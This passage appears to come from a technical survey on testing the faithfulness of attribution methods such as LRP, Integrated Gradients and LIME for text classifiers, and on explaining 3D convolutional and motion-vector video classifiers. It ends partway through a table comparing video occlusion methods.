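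For text, one can correlate the two word rankings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) ran the test on a BERT classifier explained with Integrated Gradients. The highlights looked arbitrary as soon as the first layer was random. The study also compared the explanations with those for a model trained on randomly assigned labels. Such a model can memorise its training texts but has no real topic or sentiment to learn.

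Passing a weight randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights in some way. Gradient times input passes easily on a transformer, although it loses nearly all its relevance at layer normalisation. Results on short texts also need careful interpretation, because two unrelated rankings of five words have the same top word a fifth of the time.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests explanation methods for biases of their own. It uses classifiers trained on data in which no particular word or position is linked to a class. If a method still consistently gives higher relevance to some words or to the start of the text, the bias probably comes from the method.

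### Deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The deletion tests on newsgroup posts and the insertion tests on transformers both trace a curve of the prediction as words disappear or return in order of relevance. A common summary of the deletion curve is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x)-f(x^{(i)})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $x^{(i)}$ is the text without its $i$ highest-ranked words. A good ranking makes the prediction fall early, which gives a large area.

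DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, popularised two simpler measures. Both start with a set of top-ranked words $r$ and the probability $m$ that the model gives its predicted class:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a document a probability of 0.90. Removing the top words lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50, and the model depended heavily on these words. Keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05, and the words are almost enough for the prediction by themselves. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The two measures are easy to mix up. The text of *Explanation Bias is a Product* describes sufficiency as the effect of removing the top words, although the paper's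 formula keeps them.

The result also depends on how many words count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number of words that people highlighted in each dataset or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

When a model is confident, its class scores can change a lot while its probabilities barely change. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.009. In log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)), the same fall is 2.31, close to the 2.60 for the fall from 0.90 to 0.40. With two classes, the log-odds equal the difference between the class scores, and an LRP explanation should divide this difference among the inputs.

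Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations differently. For example, suppose a classifier gives the review "enjoyable, not bad" a 0.90 probability of being positive.

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enjoyable | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| not | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness favours "not", because deleting it leaves "enjoyable, bad". Sufficiency favours "enjoyable", because "not" means little alone. Neither answer is a mistake.

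*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error from using the relevances to predict how much the score will change when the input changes. It depends on the size of the relevances, so doubling them all can make infidelity much worse. Doubling doesn't affect the other two measures because they depend only on which words rank highest.

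Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know which words to remove from a rejected post needs comprehensiveness, while sufficiency is better for a short excerpt that supports the decision.

### The objection to deletion

All of these measures except conservation and randomised weights depend on how the model responds to an altered text, and that response may have little to do with the missing words.

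The main problem is that a text with zeroed or missing words is unlike anything in the training data. If removing words lowers the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.40, the model may have relied on those words, or it may be reacting unpredictably to a broken sentence. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned classifiers on ordinary text and then masked every token in the input. The classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, which a sensible classifier would match even with no words to read.

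Results also depend on how words are removed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared two removal methods on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. For one explanation method, comprehensiveness was 0.598 when a mask token replaced each removed word and 0.664 with the other removal method. The paper also found negative sufficiency on descriptions of patients, meaning that the top words alone gave a higher probability than the full text. It suggests that irrelevant sentences in the full text had lowered the model's confidence. But the model may instead be overconfident on the top words alone, because a bare list of symptoms is an unusual input.

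Comparing a ranking with random deletion only partly solves this problem. A ranking can beat random deletion by putting first the words whose removal most damages the grammar, even if the model did not use them as evidence.

Redundant words cause a separate problem, because each one hides the effect of removing the other, as "shuttle" and "orbit" did in the three-word example. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has four yes-or-no inputs. The model adds 0.7 to its output if either of the first two is present and 0.3 if either of the last two is. Deleting any one input changes nothing, so even the best order has an AOPC of only 0.60. If the model instead requires both inputs in each pair, the best order reaches 0.925, because deleting one input removes its pair's whole contribution.

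Deletion also treats words as independent. In "not bad", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, so the test measures the effect of reversing an opinion instead of removing it. Jacovi and Goldberg identify independence as an assumption behind all such tests, without endorsing it. Removing words in groups helps. LIME deletes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, LIME and two similar methods achieved higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency than leave-one-out. A tester can also delete whole phrases or clauses.

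### Replies to the objection

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* makes masked text familiar to the classifier by mixing masked and unmasked texts during fine-tuning. The resulting classifiers respond sensibly even to fully masked texts and lose no accuracy on ordinary ones. Training takes about twice as many passes through the data, though, and was unstable on two reasoning tasks. However, an auditor with a finished model would have to retrain it first, and the results would apply only to the retrained version.

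Another reply is to fill each gap with likely words. A language model proposes replacements $w$ for the word at position $i$, and the tester averages the classifier's predictions, weighted by how likely each replacement is:

$$\text{effect}_i=f(x)-\sum_w p(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{i\leftarrow w})$$

Suppose a classifier gives "a superb film" a positive probability of 0.95. For the position of "superb", the language model proposes "superb" with probability 0.5, "fine" with 0.3 and "dull" with 0.2. The classifier gives the resulting texts positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 0.735, so the effect of "superb" is 0.95 − 0.735 = 0.215. The texts stay fluent, but the method makes redundancy worse. If the rest of the review is full of praise, the language model will mostly propose more praise, and "superb" will seem to have almost no effect.

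Normalised scores deal with differences between models. Edin and colleagues take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Both outputs are 1, and in both cases the weights are a perfect explanation. Yet comprehensiveness, measured as AOPC, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, just because the second relies on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could reach:

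$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both explanations now score 1. The limits also differ greatly between real models. On one dataset, the average upper limit was 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be excellent or poor depending on the model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compared unnormalised scores across models.

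Trying every order is possible only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, beam search extends a few of the most promising orders one word at a time. Normalisation cannot change which of two explanations scores higher on a single text, but it can change their averages over many texts. It does not fix the problem of unfamiliar inputs and may make it worse, because the search for the upper limit will favour orders that score well when the classifier responds strangely to a broken text.

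Researchers at the company Guide Labs have built the main objection into a definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it relative to a set of changes to the input and require two properties:

- **Agreement:** the relevances predict the effect of each change on the class score to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training included inputs changed in this way.

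If two words have relevances of 2 and 1, masking both should lower the class score by 3. If the score actually falls by 2.8, the prediction is off by 0.2. A model trained only on complete texts fails the validity requirement, however accurate the prediction is. Madsen and colleagues meet this requirement by training their own language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct masked text from the start.

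Training with masks provides validity, but redundancy remains a problem for agreement. Their measure of a token's importance is the change in score when only that token is masked, so agreement is automatic for single masks. But if either of two words is enough for a prediction, both get zero importance, which implies that masking both will also change nothing. A useful test of agreement therefore has to remove several words at once.

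### Comparisons across datasets

Researchers still mostly test new methods by deleting or zeroing words. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared ten token rankings on Llama 3.1 8B. For each ranking, they measured the probability of the correct answer after zeroing the top-ranked tokens and again after zeroing all the others, then subtracted the first probability from the second. The table gives this difference in percentage points for seven of the rankings. LTP is their own method, and DePass is a recent method that tracks each token's contribution forwards through the network.

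| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Only the film reviews are a classification task, and their results are the least clear. DePass was competitive on the other two datasets but far worse than random on reviews. Zeroing the tokens that LTP ranked highest still left the average probability of the correct answer at 69%, compared with 18% for questions about a passage. Reviews tend to repeat their verdict, and a model can guess correctly half the time when there are two possible answers. LTP borrows its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP, but the comparison includes no LRP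 method.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025) tested *Contrast-CAT* against eleven rival methods for BERT, including three older versions of LRP. Contrast-CAT compares BERT's internal activations for a text with those for texts from other classes. On four datasets of reviews, its area over the deletion curve was on average 1.30 times that of the runner-up. Part of this lead comes from how the method selects its maps. It creates many candidates for each text, runs a deletion test on them, and keeps only those that score at least one standard deviation above the average. Han and colleagues then evaluate the result with another deletion test. A fair comparison would let every method choose among candidates in the same way.

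*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that the conclusions of faithfulness tests vary across tasks and models, and describes their validation as an open problem. Repeating a test on one's own classifier is therefore safer than relying on a published ranking.

### Planted shortcuts

A tester can avoid deletion by teaching the model a rule whose evidence is known. The arithmetic tasks for LSTMs did this with artificial data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, do it with real reviews and comments:

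1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset, and a rule that links them to a class.
2. Insert the tokens into copies of real texts, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data. The researchers made the dataset 20% larger in this way.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that contain the shortcut. The first model should be almost always right, and the second should be right only by chance.
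5. Count how many of the planted tokens each explanation method puts at the top of its ranking.

Step 4 is the most important because it shows that the model uses the shortcut. All the models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

The researchers tried three rules. In the simplest, one token determines the class. In the second, that token counts only if another token is also present. In the third, the class depends on the order of two tokens. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method found in film reviews.

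| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

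Ranking words by the length of their gradients gives the same order as sensitivity analysis, which LRP had easily beaten on newsgroup posts. Here, however, gradient length is the best method for BERT, and Bastings and colleagues recommend it for finding simple shortcuts in such a model. A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On BERT, Integrated Gradients found 99% of the single tokens in reviews when its reference text consisted of mask tokens, but 28% when it consisted of padding.

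The test slightly favours unsigned methods. In an ordered pair, the second token would indicate the opposite class if it came first, so a faithful signed method might give it negative relevance. The token would then rank near the bottom and count as a miss. The test also doesn't show how well methods find subtler cues, since a model may use ordinary words differently from an invented token that perfectly predicts the class.

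LRP was not among the methods tested. The rule with a token in context would be a revealing test for LRP, because the second token works like the moneybag in the coin game, and the all-to-signal rule gave the moneybag no relevance.

### Documents stitched together from different classes

Poerner and colleagues devised a test that requires no retraining and keeps sentences intact. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them in groups of ten and classified the resulting hybrid documents. If the network chose sci.electronics, the word ranked most relevant to that class should come from a sentence in a sci.electronics post. The table gives the share of newsgroup hybrids that passed this test. LIMSSE, their variant of LIME, learns from the network's responses to short fragments of the text.

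| Method | GRU | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Length of gradient | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Random word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

LRP and gradient times input perform equally well on the convolutional network, where they are nearly the same calculation, but LRP is much better on the LSTM. The length of the gradient works very well on BERT, but on the LSTM it is barely better than picking words at random.

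The test assumes that the evidence for a class comes from documents of that class. This is reasonable for topics but less so for opinions, since favourable reviews often contain complaints. With only two classes, a random word comes from a review of the correct class about two thirds of the time, which makes the methods harder to tell apart.

A deeper weakness is that the correct answers come from human labels, not from the model. A method that ignored the network and picked the word most typical of the class would score very well. A high score is therefore good evidence only for methods that also pass the randomised-weights test.

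Poerner and colleagues also tested networks that predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, for which the subject should be the most relevant word. When the prediction was right, LRP ranked the subject first in 86% to 91% of sentences. LIMSSE, the best method for topics, did so in only 62% to 67%, no better than always choosing the word just before the verb. Its fragments contain at most six words, so it cannot detect a dependence over a longer distance.

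### Agreement with human highlights

Comparison with the words that people highlight should come last, because it measures plausibility. ERASER reports both plausibility and faithfulness for the same models. It measures agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the highlighted words are near the top of the explanation's ranking.

| Method | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Passage questions: agreement | Passage questions: comprehensiveness |
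|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 |

On both datasets, ranking the methods by agreement with human highlights reverses their order by comprehensiveness, apart from the random ranking. Choosing the method that best matched human highlights would have selected attention, which had the least effect on the prediction. But LIME was best by both standards when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

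Human highlights also depend on the instructions. On those sentence pairs, annotators had to mark words in both sentences if they contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second if the pair was neutral. In several datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the answer, but not all of it, so a method loses points if it finds a different passage that also justifies the answer.

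### Using explanations to repair a classifier

Another way to test explanations is to see whether people can do something useful with them. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to repair convolutional text classifiers using LRP. Each network had 30 features, which are the filter outputs that feed the final layer. The researchers used LRP to trace each feature's value back to the words in the training texts, and drew the phrases that activated it most as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers decided which class each cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with how the network used a feature, the researchers disabled that feature and retrained only the final layer.

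A preliminary experiment on restaurant reviews divided the features into three groups of ten according to the workers' ratings. Disabling the highest-rated group reduced performance most, while disabling the lowest-rated group improved it slightly. The workers' ratings therefore reflected how much each feature contributed to the network's performance.

The next experiment used short biographies to predict whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. The original networks often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After the researchers disabled about 11 features, the gap between the genders fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positive rates and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negative rates. Some clouds mixed gender with occupation, as in "she supervises nursing students", and most workers had accepted them. When one annotator rejected every cloud with prominent gendered terms, bias fell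 further, and the F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.933.

The method also helped with the names in 20 Newsgroups. Classifiers trained to separate posts on Christianity from those on atheism had learned names such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Disabling about 14 features lowered the F1 score on similar posts from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist web pages, where those names don't help.

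Following the crowd's answers did not always help, and on a dataset of abusive messages it increased gender bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept them. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced bias on that dataset but lowered F1 by 4%. Results for LSTMs were weaker, possibly because the word clouds did not represent their features accurately.

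These repairs are better evidence than the imaginary system with its random highlights, because people changed the model and its behaviour usually changed as one would expect from the word clouds. But they are weak evidence for LRP in particular. In these networks, max-pooling already identifies the phrase that activates each feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that their word clouds are equivalent to showing those phrases directly, so the experiments do not test how LRP divides relevance among the words within each phrase.

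## Explaining convolutional and motion-vector video classifiers

Action recognition means assigning a video to a class such as "sit-up" or "tumbling". An explanation has to show when the evidence appeared as well as where in the frame. *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain* (Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply LRP to video. Its classifier, which was not a neural network, took movement as input instead of pictures. *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2018) explained a 3D convolutional network, which processes the pixels themselves.

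### From a linear classifier to blocks of movement

Video files are small partly because most frames store only how they differ from their neighbours. For each block of 16 × 16 pixels, the file contains a motion vector, which gives the block's displacement from one frame to another. Kantorov and Laptev (2014), in *Efficient feature extraction, encoding and classification for action recognition*, built a classifier on these vectors:

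1. **Describe local movement.** A descriptor covers 32 × 32 pixels and 15 frames. It counts how much of the movement in each part of this volume goes in each of eight directions, and how much of the volume is still.
2. **Summarise the video.** A mixture of 256 Gaussian distributions, fitted to the training videos, represents typical kinds of movement. The Fisher vector records how far the video's descriptors deviate, on average, from the mean and variance of each distribution. It has the same length for every video.
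3. **Classify.** A linear SVM computes a class score from the Fisher vector.

Reading the stored motion vectors is much faster than computing movement from the pixels, and only slightly less accurate. On HMDB51, a dataset of 51 actions, the classifier correctly labeled 45.4% of videos with one type of motion descriptor alone, and 46.7% when it also used an appearance descriptor. A far slower method reached 48.3%.

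*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already presented LRP rules for Fisher vector classifiers applied to photographs. The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag was a model of this kind. Its average precision for horses was within about one point of a deep network's, so the test results did not reveal the fault.

The backward pass first gives each dimension $d$ of the Fisher vector a relevance $R_d$, by the same formula as for the newsgroup SVM. The Fisher vector is an average over descriptors, so each dimension's relevance can then go to the descriptors in proportion to what they added:

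$$R_d=w_d\,\phi(x)_d+\frac{b}{D},\qquad R_l=\sum_d\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'}m_d(l')+\varepsilon_d}\,R_d$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the Fisher vector after normalisation, $D$ is its length, $m_d(l)$ is what descriptor $l$ added to dimension $d$, and $\varepsilon_d$ is a stabiliser with the sign of the sum. For a dimension that records deviation from a mean,

$$m_d(l)=\frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\cdot\frac{l_r-\mu_{k,r}}{\sigma_{k,r}}$$

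where $\gamma_k(l)$ is the probability that the descriptor belongs to distribution $k$, $\pi_k$ is that distribution's weight in the mixture, and $\mu_{k,r}$ and $\sigma_{k,r}$ are its mean and standard deviation for component $r$. Finally, each descriptor spreads its relevance evenly over the area it covers. The normalisation divides the whole vector by its length, and this divisor gets no relevance, just as in LRP for transformers.

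Deviations from a mean can be positive or negative, so they often cancel. Suppose three descriptors add 0.5, 0.4 and −0.8 to a dimension with a relevance of 2.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stabiliser | 10 | 8 | −16 | 2 |
| Stabiliser of 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Absolute values | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 2 |

The first rule inflates the values. The third conserves the total but gives the most relevance to a descriptor whose contribution opposed those of the other two. Bach and colleagues compared all three by adding noise to the highest-ranked regions of photographs and measuring how fast the class score fell. A large stabiliser, $\varepsilon=100$, gave the best maps even though it breaks conservation.

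Samek and colleagues show the explanation for an HMDB51 video that the motion-vector classifier correctly labelled "sit-up". Most of the relevance fell on the blocks around the person's upper body. Relevance per frame was higher while the person was moving up or down, so the explanation also located the action in time. Srinivasan and colleagues found that in many of the dataset's videos, a few frames accounted for most of the prediction.

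The sit-up map is plausible, but this classifier had few misleading cues to rely on. It received no colour or texture, so it could not have recognised the exercise by the gym mat. Motion vectors are also imperfect records of movement, because the encoder selects them to reduce file size and a moving camera produces them across the whole frame. The timing is also approximate. If relevance spreads evenly over a 15-frame descriptor, the curve over time is smoothed across about half a second of ordinary video.

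### Relevance per pixel and per frame in a 3D network

Anders and colleagues explained C3D, a network for 16-frame clips that Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) presented in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. Its filters cover 3 × 3 pixels and three successive frames, so they can respond to changes between frames as well as to shapes. Tran and colleagues found that filters restricted to a single frame did significantly worse. C3D has eight convolutional layers, five max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers before the output. Pooling gradually reduces the 16 time steps to one, so the fully connected layers receive a single summary of the clip.

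LRP works on this network much as it does on an image network:

1. **Run the clip forwards.** Choose a class and start from its score.
2. **Hidden layers.** Use the z-plus rule, which follows positive contributions only.
3. **Pooling layers.** Divide relevance among the values in each window in proportion to their size. Most of C3D's windows span two time steps. If these hold the values 3 and 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2, whereas the winner-take-all rule would assign all 8 to one moment.
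4. **First layer.** Use the z-beta rule with the lowest and highest possible pixel values.
5. **Add up.** Sum over the colour channels to get the relevance $R_{p,t}$ of pixel $p$ in frame $t$. Then sum over the pixels to get the frame relevance, and divide by the total to get each frame's share:

$$R_t=\sum_p R_{p,t},\qquad P_t=\frac{R_t}{\sum_{t'}R_{t'}}$$

If the relevances of a clip's 16 frames add up to 20 and one frame has 2.5, its share is 12.5%, twice the 6.25% it would get from an even split. Shares can be averaged across clips whose class scores differ in size. They lie between 0 and 1 here because the rules for C3D produce no negative relevance.

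With signed rules, positive and negative pixel relevance can cancel within a frame, so a frame full of conflicting evidence may look irrelevant. Each frame's share of the total relevance also becomes unstable when that total is close to zero. Plotting the positive and negative sums separately is safer.

In *Expresso-AI*, Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026) use signed frame sums to explain a network that estimates depression severity from videos of faces. They compute relevance with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The frames with the highest sums raised the estimate most, and those with the lowest sums lowered it most. The researchers presume that LRP or Integrated Gradients would give similar results because these methods also conserve the total. Conservation alone does not guarantee this, so anyone drawing conclusions about facial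 expressions should compare the methods directly. The researchers also sum relevance by facial region, such as the mouth or an eyebrow. These sums leave out relevance outside the chosen regions, so they do not add up to the network's output.

In a clip that C3D classified as "tumbling", Anders and colleagues found relevance on the gymnast's hands, especially when they touched the trampoline, but not on the trees in the background. The map from sensitivity analysis was noisier.

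### The border and lookahead effects

Anders and colleagues then explained C3D's predictions for 1,000 test videos from Sports-1M, a collection of about a million YouTube videos of 487 sports. They averaged the frame shares over all the videos and fitted two curves to the average:

$$q(t)=Bt^2+Ct+D,\qquad l(t)=Lt+A$$

A positive $B$ means relevance is higher at both ends of the clip than in the middle, which they call the border effect. A positive $L$ means relevance increases towards the end, which they call the lookahead effect. For comparison, they applied LRP to an untrained copy of the network. The approximate frame shares in the table come from the fitted quadratic curves, with frames numbered 1 to 16.

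| Analysis | $B$ | $L$ | First frame | Middle | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, trained network | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 9% | 4% | 10% |
| Sensitivity analysis, trained network | 0.0018 | −0.0012 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| LRP, untrained network | −0.0005 | −0.0002 | 5% | 7% | 4% |

In the trained network, the end frames have more than twice the relevance of the middle ones. Sensitivity analysis shows the same pattern more strongly. In the untrained network, the middle frames have the most relevance, so the border effect must come from training.

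The lookahead effect is much weaker. The fitted line rises by only about one percentage point from the first frame to the last, and sensitivity analysis gives the effect the opposite sign. One possible reason is that sensitivity analysis can mark a blank opening frame, even though it contains no evidence, because adding a player could change the score considerably.

Anders and colleagues suspected that the lookahead effect came from the title screens at the start of many videos. They checked this by moving the 16-frame window through each video in steps of eight frames. The effect was strong for windows starting at frames 0, 8 and 16, then fell to a low, constant level. This supports their explanation and suggests that the effect comes more from how people edit sports videos than from how the network processes time. A similar check is useful for any dataset before interpreting an average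 over time.

### What causes the border effect

Anders and colleagues interpret the border effect as the network's way of inferring what happened outside a clip that is too short. The first and last frames are the best guide to what happened just before and after the clip. If so, the effect should be weaker when the clip covers more time. They tested this by changing the step size, the number of frames from one selected frame to the next. At a step size of 2, the clip contains every second frame and covers twice as much time. At 1/16, it consists of one frame repeated 16 times. As predicted, the border effect was strong at small step sizes and weakened as the step size grew.

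The repeated frame is a problem for this interpretation, however, because all 16 frames are identical and none is a better guide to the rest of the video than any other. If the end frames still receive more relevance, it must be because of their position in the clip.

Padding could produce such a difference. A filter that covers three frames needs a neighbour on each side, but the first and last frames have only one. C3D therefore pads the clip at both ends, normally with zeros. A filter in a hidden layer might subtract the previous frame's value from the current one to detect change. If a feature has the value 5 in every frame, this filter outputs 5 − 5 = 0 everywhere except the first frame, where it outputs 5 − 0 = 5. A filter that subtracts the next frame's value responds only at the last frame. Each filter responds to a still clip as if it changed suddenly at one end, and LRP assigns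 the relevance that passes through these filters to the end frames.

This explanation also fits the other results. With a larger step size, more changes between frames, so the same filters also respond in the middle of the clip and relevance is no longer concentrated at the ends. The untrained network has random filters, which are unlikely to compute a clean difference between frames. It gives the end frames less relevance because a three-frame filter covers a middle frame from three positions but an end frame from only two. Comparison with an untrained network therefore rules out an effect of the architecture alone, but not one that arises when trained filters are applied to the padding.

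Image networks provide evidence that padding can matter this much. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) placed the same picture in the top left or bottom right corner of a black image. A network with a single convolutional layer learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly, although it kept only its strongest response and discarded where that response occurred. ResNet-18, a deeper network, could do so even when the picture was 128 pixels from the edge. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that padding with zeros gives a network more information about position than repeating or mirroring the edge does. *ConvNet Architecture Search for Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2017) inspected the filters of another 3D network trained on Sports-1M and found that all of them varied over time, which a filter must do to detect change.

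A third possibility is that the first and last frames are useful because they are furthest apart. An object that moves slightly from one frame to the next moves much further over 16 frames, so comparing the first and last reveals slow movement best. This could contribute to the effect in ordinary clips, but not in clips that repeat a single frame, because nothing moves in them.

Z-plus maps depend mostly on the lower layers, so the border effect could come from filters that respond at the ends of a clip but have little influence on the predicted class. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because sensitivity analysis, which does not use the z-plus rule, shows the same effect.

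Padding is therefore probably at least part of the cause, and the published experiments do not show that the network uses the end frames to make up for missing context. Two further tests would help:

- **Change the padding.** Pad the clip with copies of its end frames instead of zeros, in every layer, and explain the repeated frame again. If the border effect disappears, padding caused it. Accuracy on ordinary clips needs checking as well, because the network was trained with the original padding.
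- **Shift the clip.** Move the window by eight frames, so that the last frame of one clip becomes a middle frame of the next. If the frame loses most of its relevance, its position mattered more than its content.

Using every second frame instead of consecutive frames raised the network's top-five accuracy (how often the correct sport was among its top five predictions) from 60% to about 61%, without retraining. This small gain is weak evidence that the border effect points to a fault. Accuracy fell again at larger step sizes although the border effect kept weakening, so reducing the effect does not in itself improve the classifier. Anders and colleagues also picked the best of ten step sizes after seeing the results for all of them. Averaging predictions over several clips is probably a better way to add context. Tran and colleagues reached 84.4% top-five accuracy on Sports-1M this way,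 using ten clips from each video.

Uneven relevance over time also occurs in newer models. *READ* (2026) shows maps for two violin-playing clips that VideoMamba, a state-space model, classified correctly. The first frame had the highest relevance in both. Neither has a matching peak at the end, so the cause may well be different, but the shift test would be just as informative.

### Activation maps and feature pyramids

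Methods based on activation maps are easier to apply than LRP because they need no separate rule for each type of layer. *Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis et al., 2019) multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its weight for the chosen class. It drops features whose weight is below a threshold, adds up the rest and stretches the result to the size of the clip. Grad-CAM for 3D networks differs mainly in using gradients as the weights. Both methods are very fast and require no changes to the network.

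The weakness of methods like Grad-CAM is their low resolution, especially in time. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2023), in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, applied Grad-CAM to networks that take clips of 16 frames and 112 × 112 pixels. The last convolutional layer had a 4 × 4 grid of positions and a single time step. Stretching such a map over 16 frames gives every frame the same picture, so it can't show when anything happened. The number of time steps in the last convolutional layer is therefore worth checking before using one of these methods.

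Even a layer with several time steps can produce a misleading map. In a clip of someone opening a door, Stergiou and colleagues saw high values first on the moving hand and later on the moving door. After the door left the picture, the values stayed high where it had been. The network may have used the empty space. But each position in a late layer combines information from a large area and several frames, so the map may instead lag behind the movement.

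In *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation*, Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019) trace a class back through the network's layers. They multiply the features entering the output layer by the class weights, rescale the products to between 0 and 1, and keep the features above a threshold. For each of these, they find the filter that produced it, average that filter's weights and its inputs over space and time, and multiply the two averages, again keeping the strongest features. Repeating this down the network yields a tree of filters associated with the class, and each filter's response can be overlaid on the clip.

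The method handles residual connections and branches, and the researchers ran it on six kinds of 3D network. It helps find which early features feed a late one. But the result depends on the threshold, and the averaging during the search discards where and when each response occurred. The method also doesn't divide the class score, so users can't check the results against a total or tell how much of the score a branch of the tree accounts for.

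### Occlusion that follows movement

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of a network. On video, the obvious version blanks out a box that covers the same pixels in several successive frames, but a moving object soon leaves the box. Uchiyama and colleagues make the mask follow the object:

1. Place points eight pixels apart across the first frame, which gives 196 points.
2. Use optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, to track every point through the clip.
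3. Cover a square of 16 × 16 pixels around the point in each frame. Combine it with the masks of other points that move in a similar way, so that a whole person or object disappears.
4. Classify the clip once for each combined mask. The more the class score falls, the more important the covered region.

A faster version estimates the effect of most masks from the gradient instead of classifying each masked clip. The table compares both versions with other methods on 3,783 clips from UCF101, a dataset of 101 actions. The scores are average class probabilities in deletion and insertion tests on pixels, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. STEP searches for a smooth mask by repeated optimisation.

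| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.203 | 0.656 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion with fixed boxes | 0.149 | 0.631 | 4.76 |
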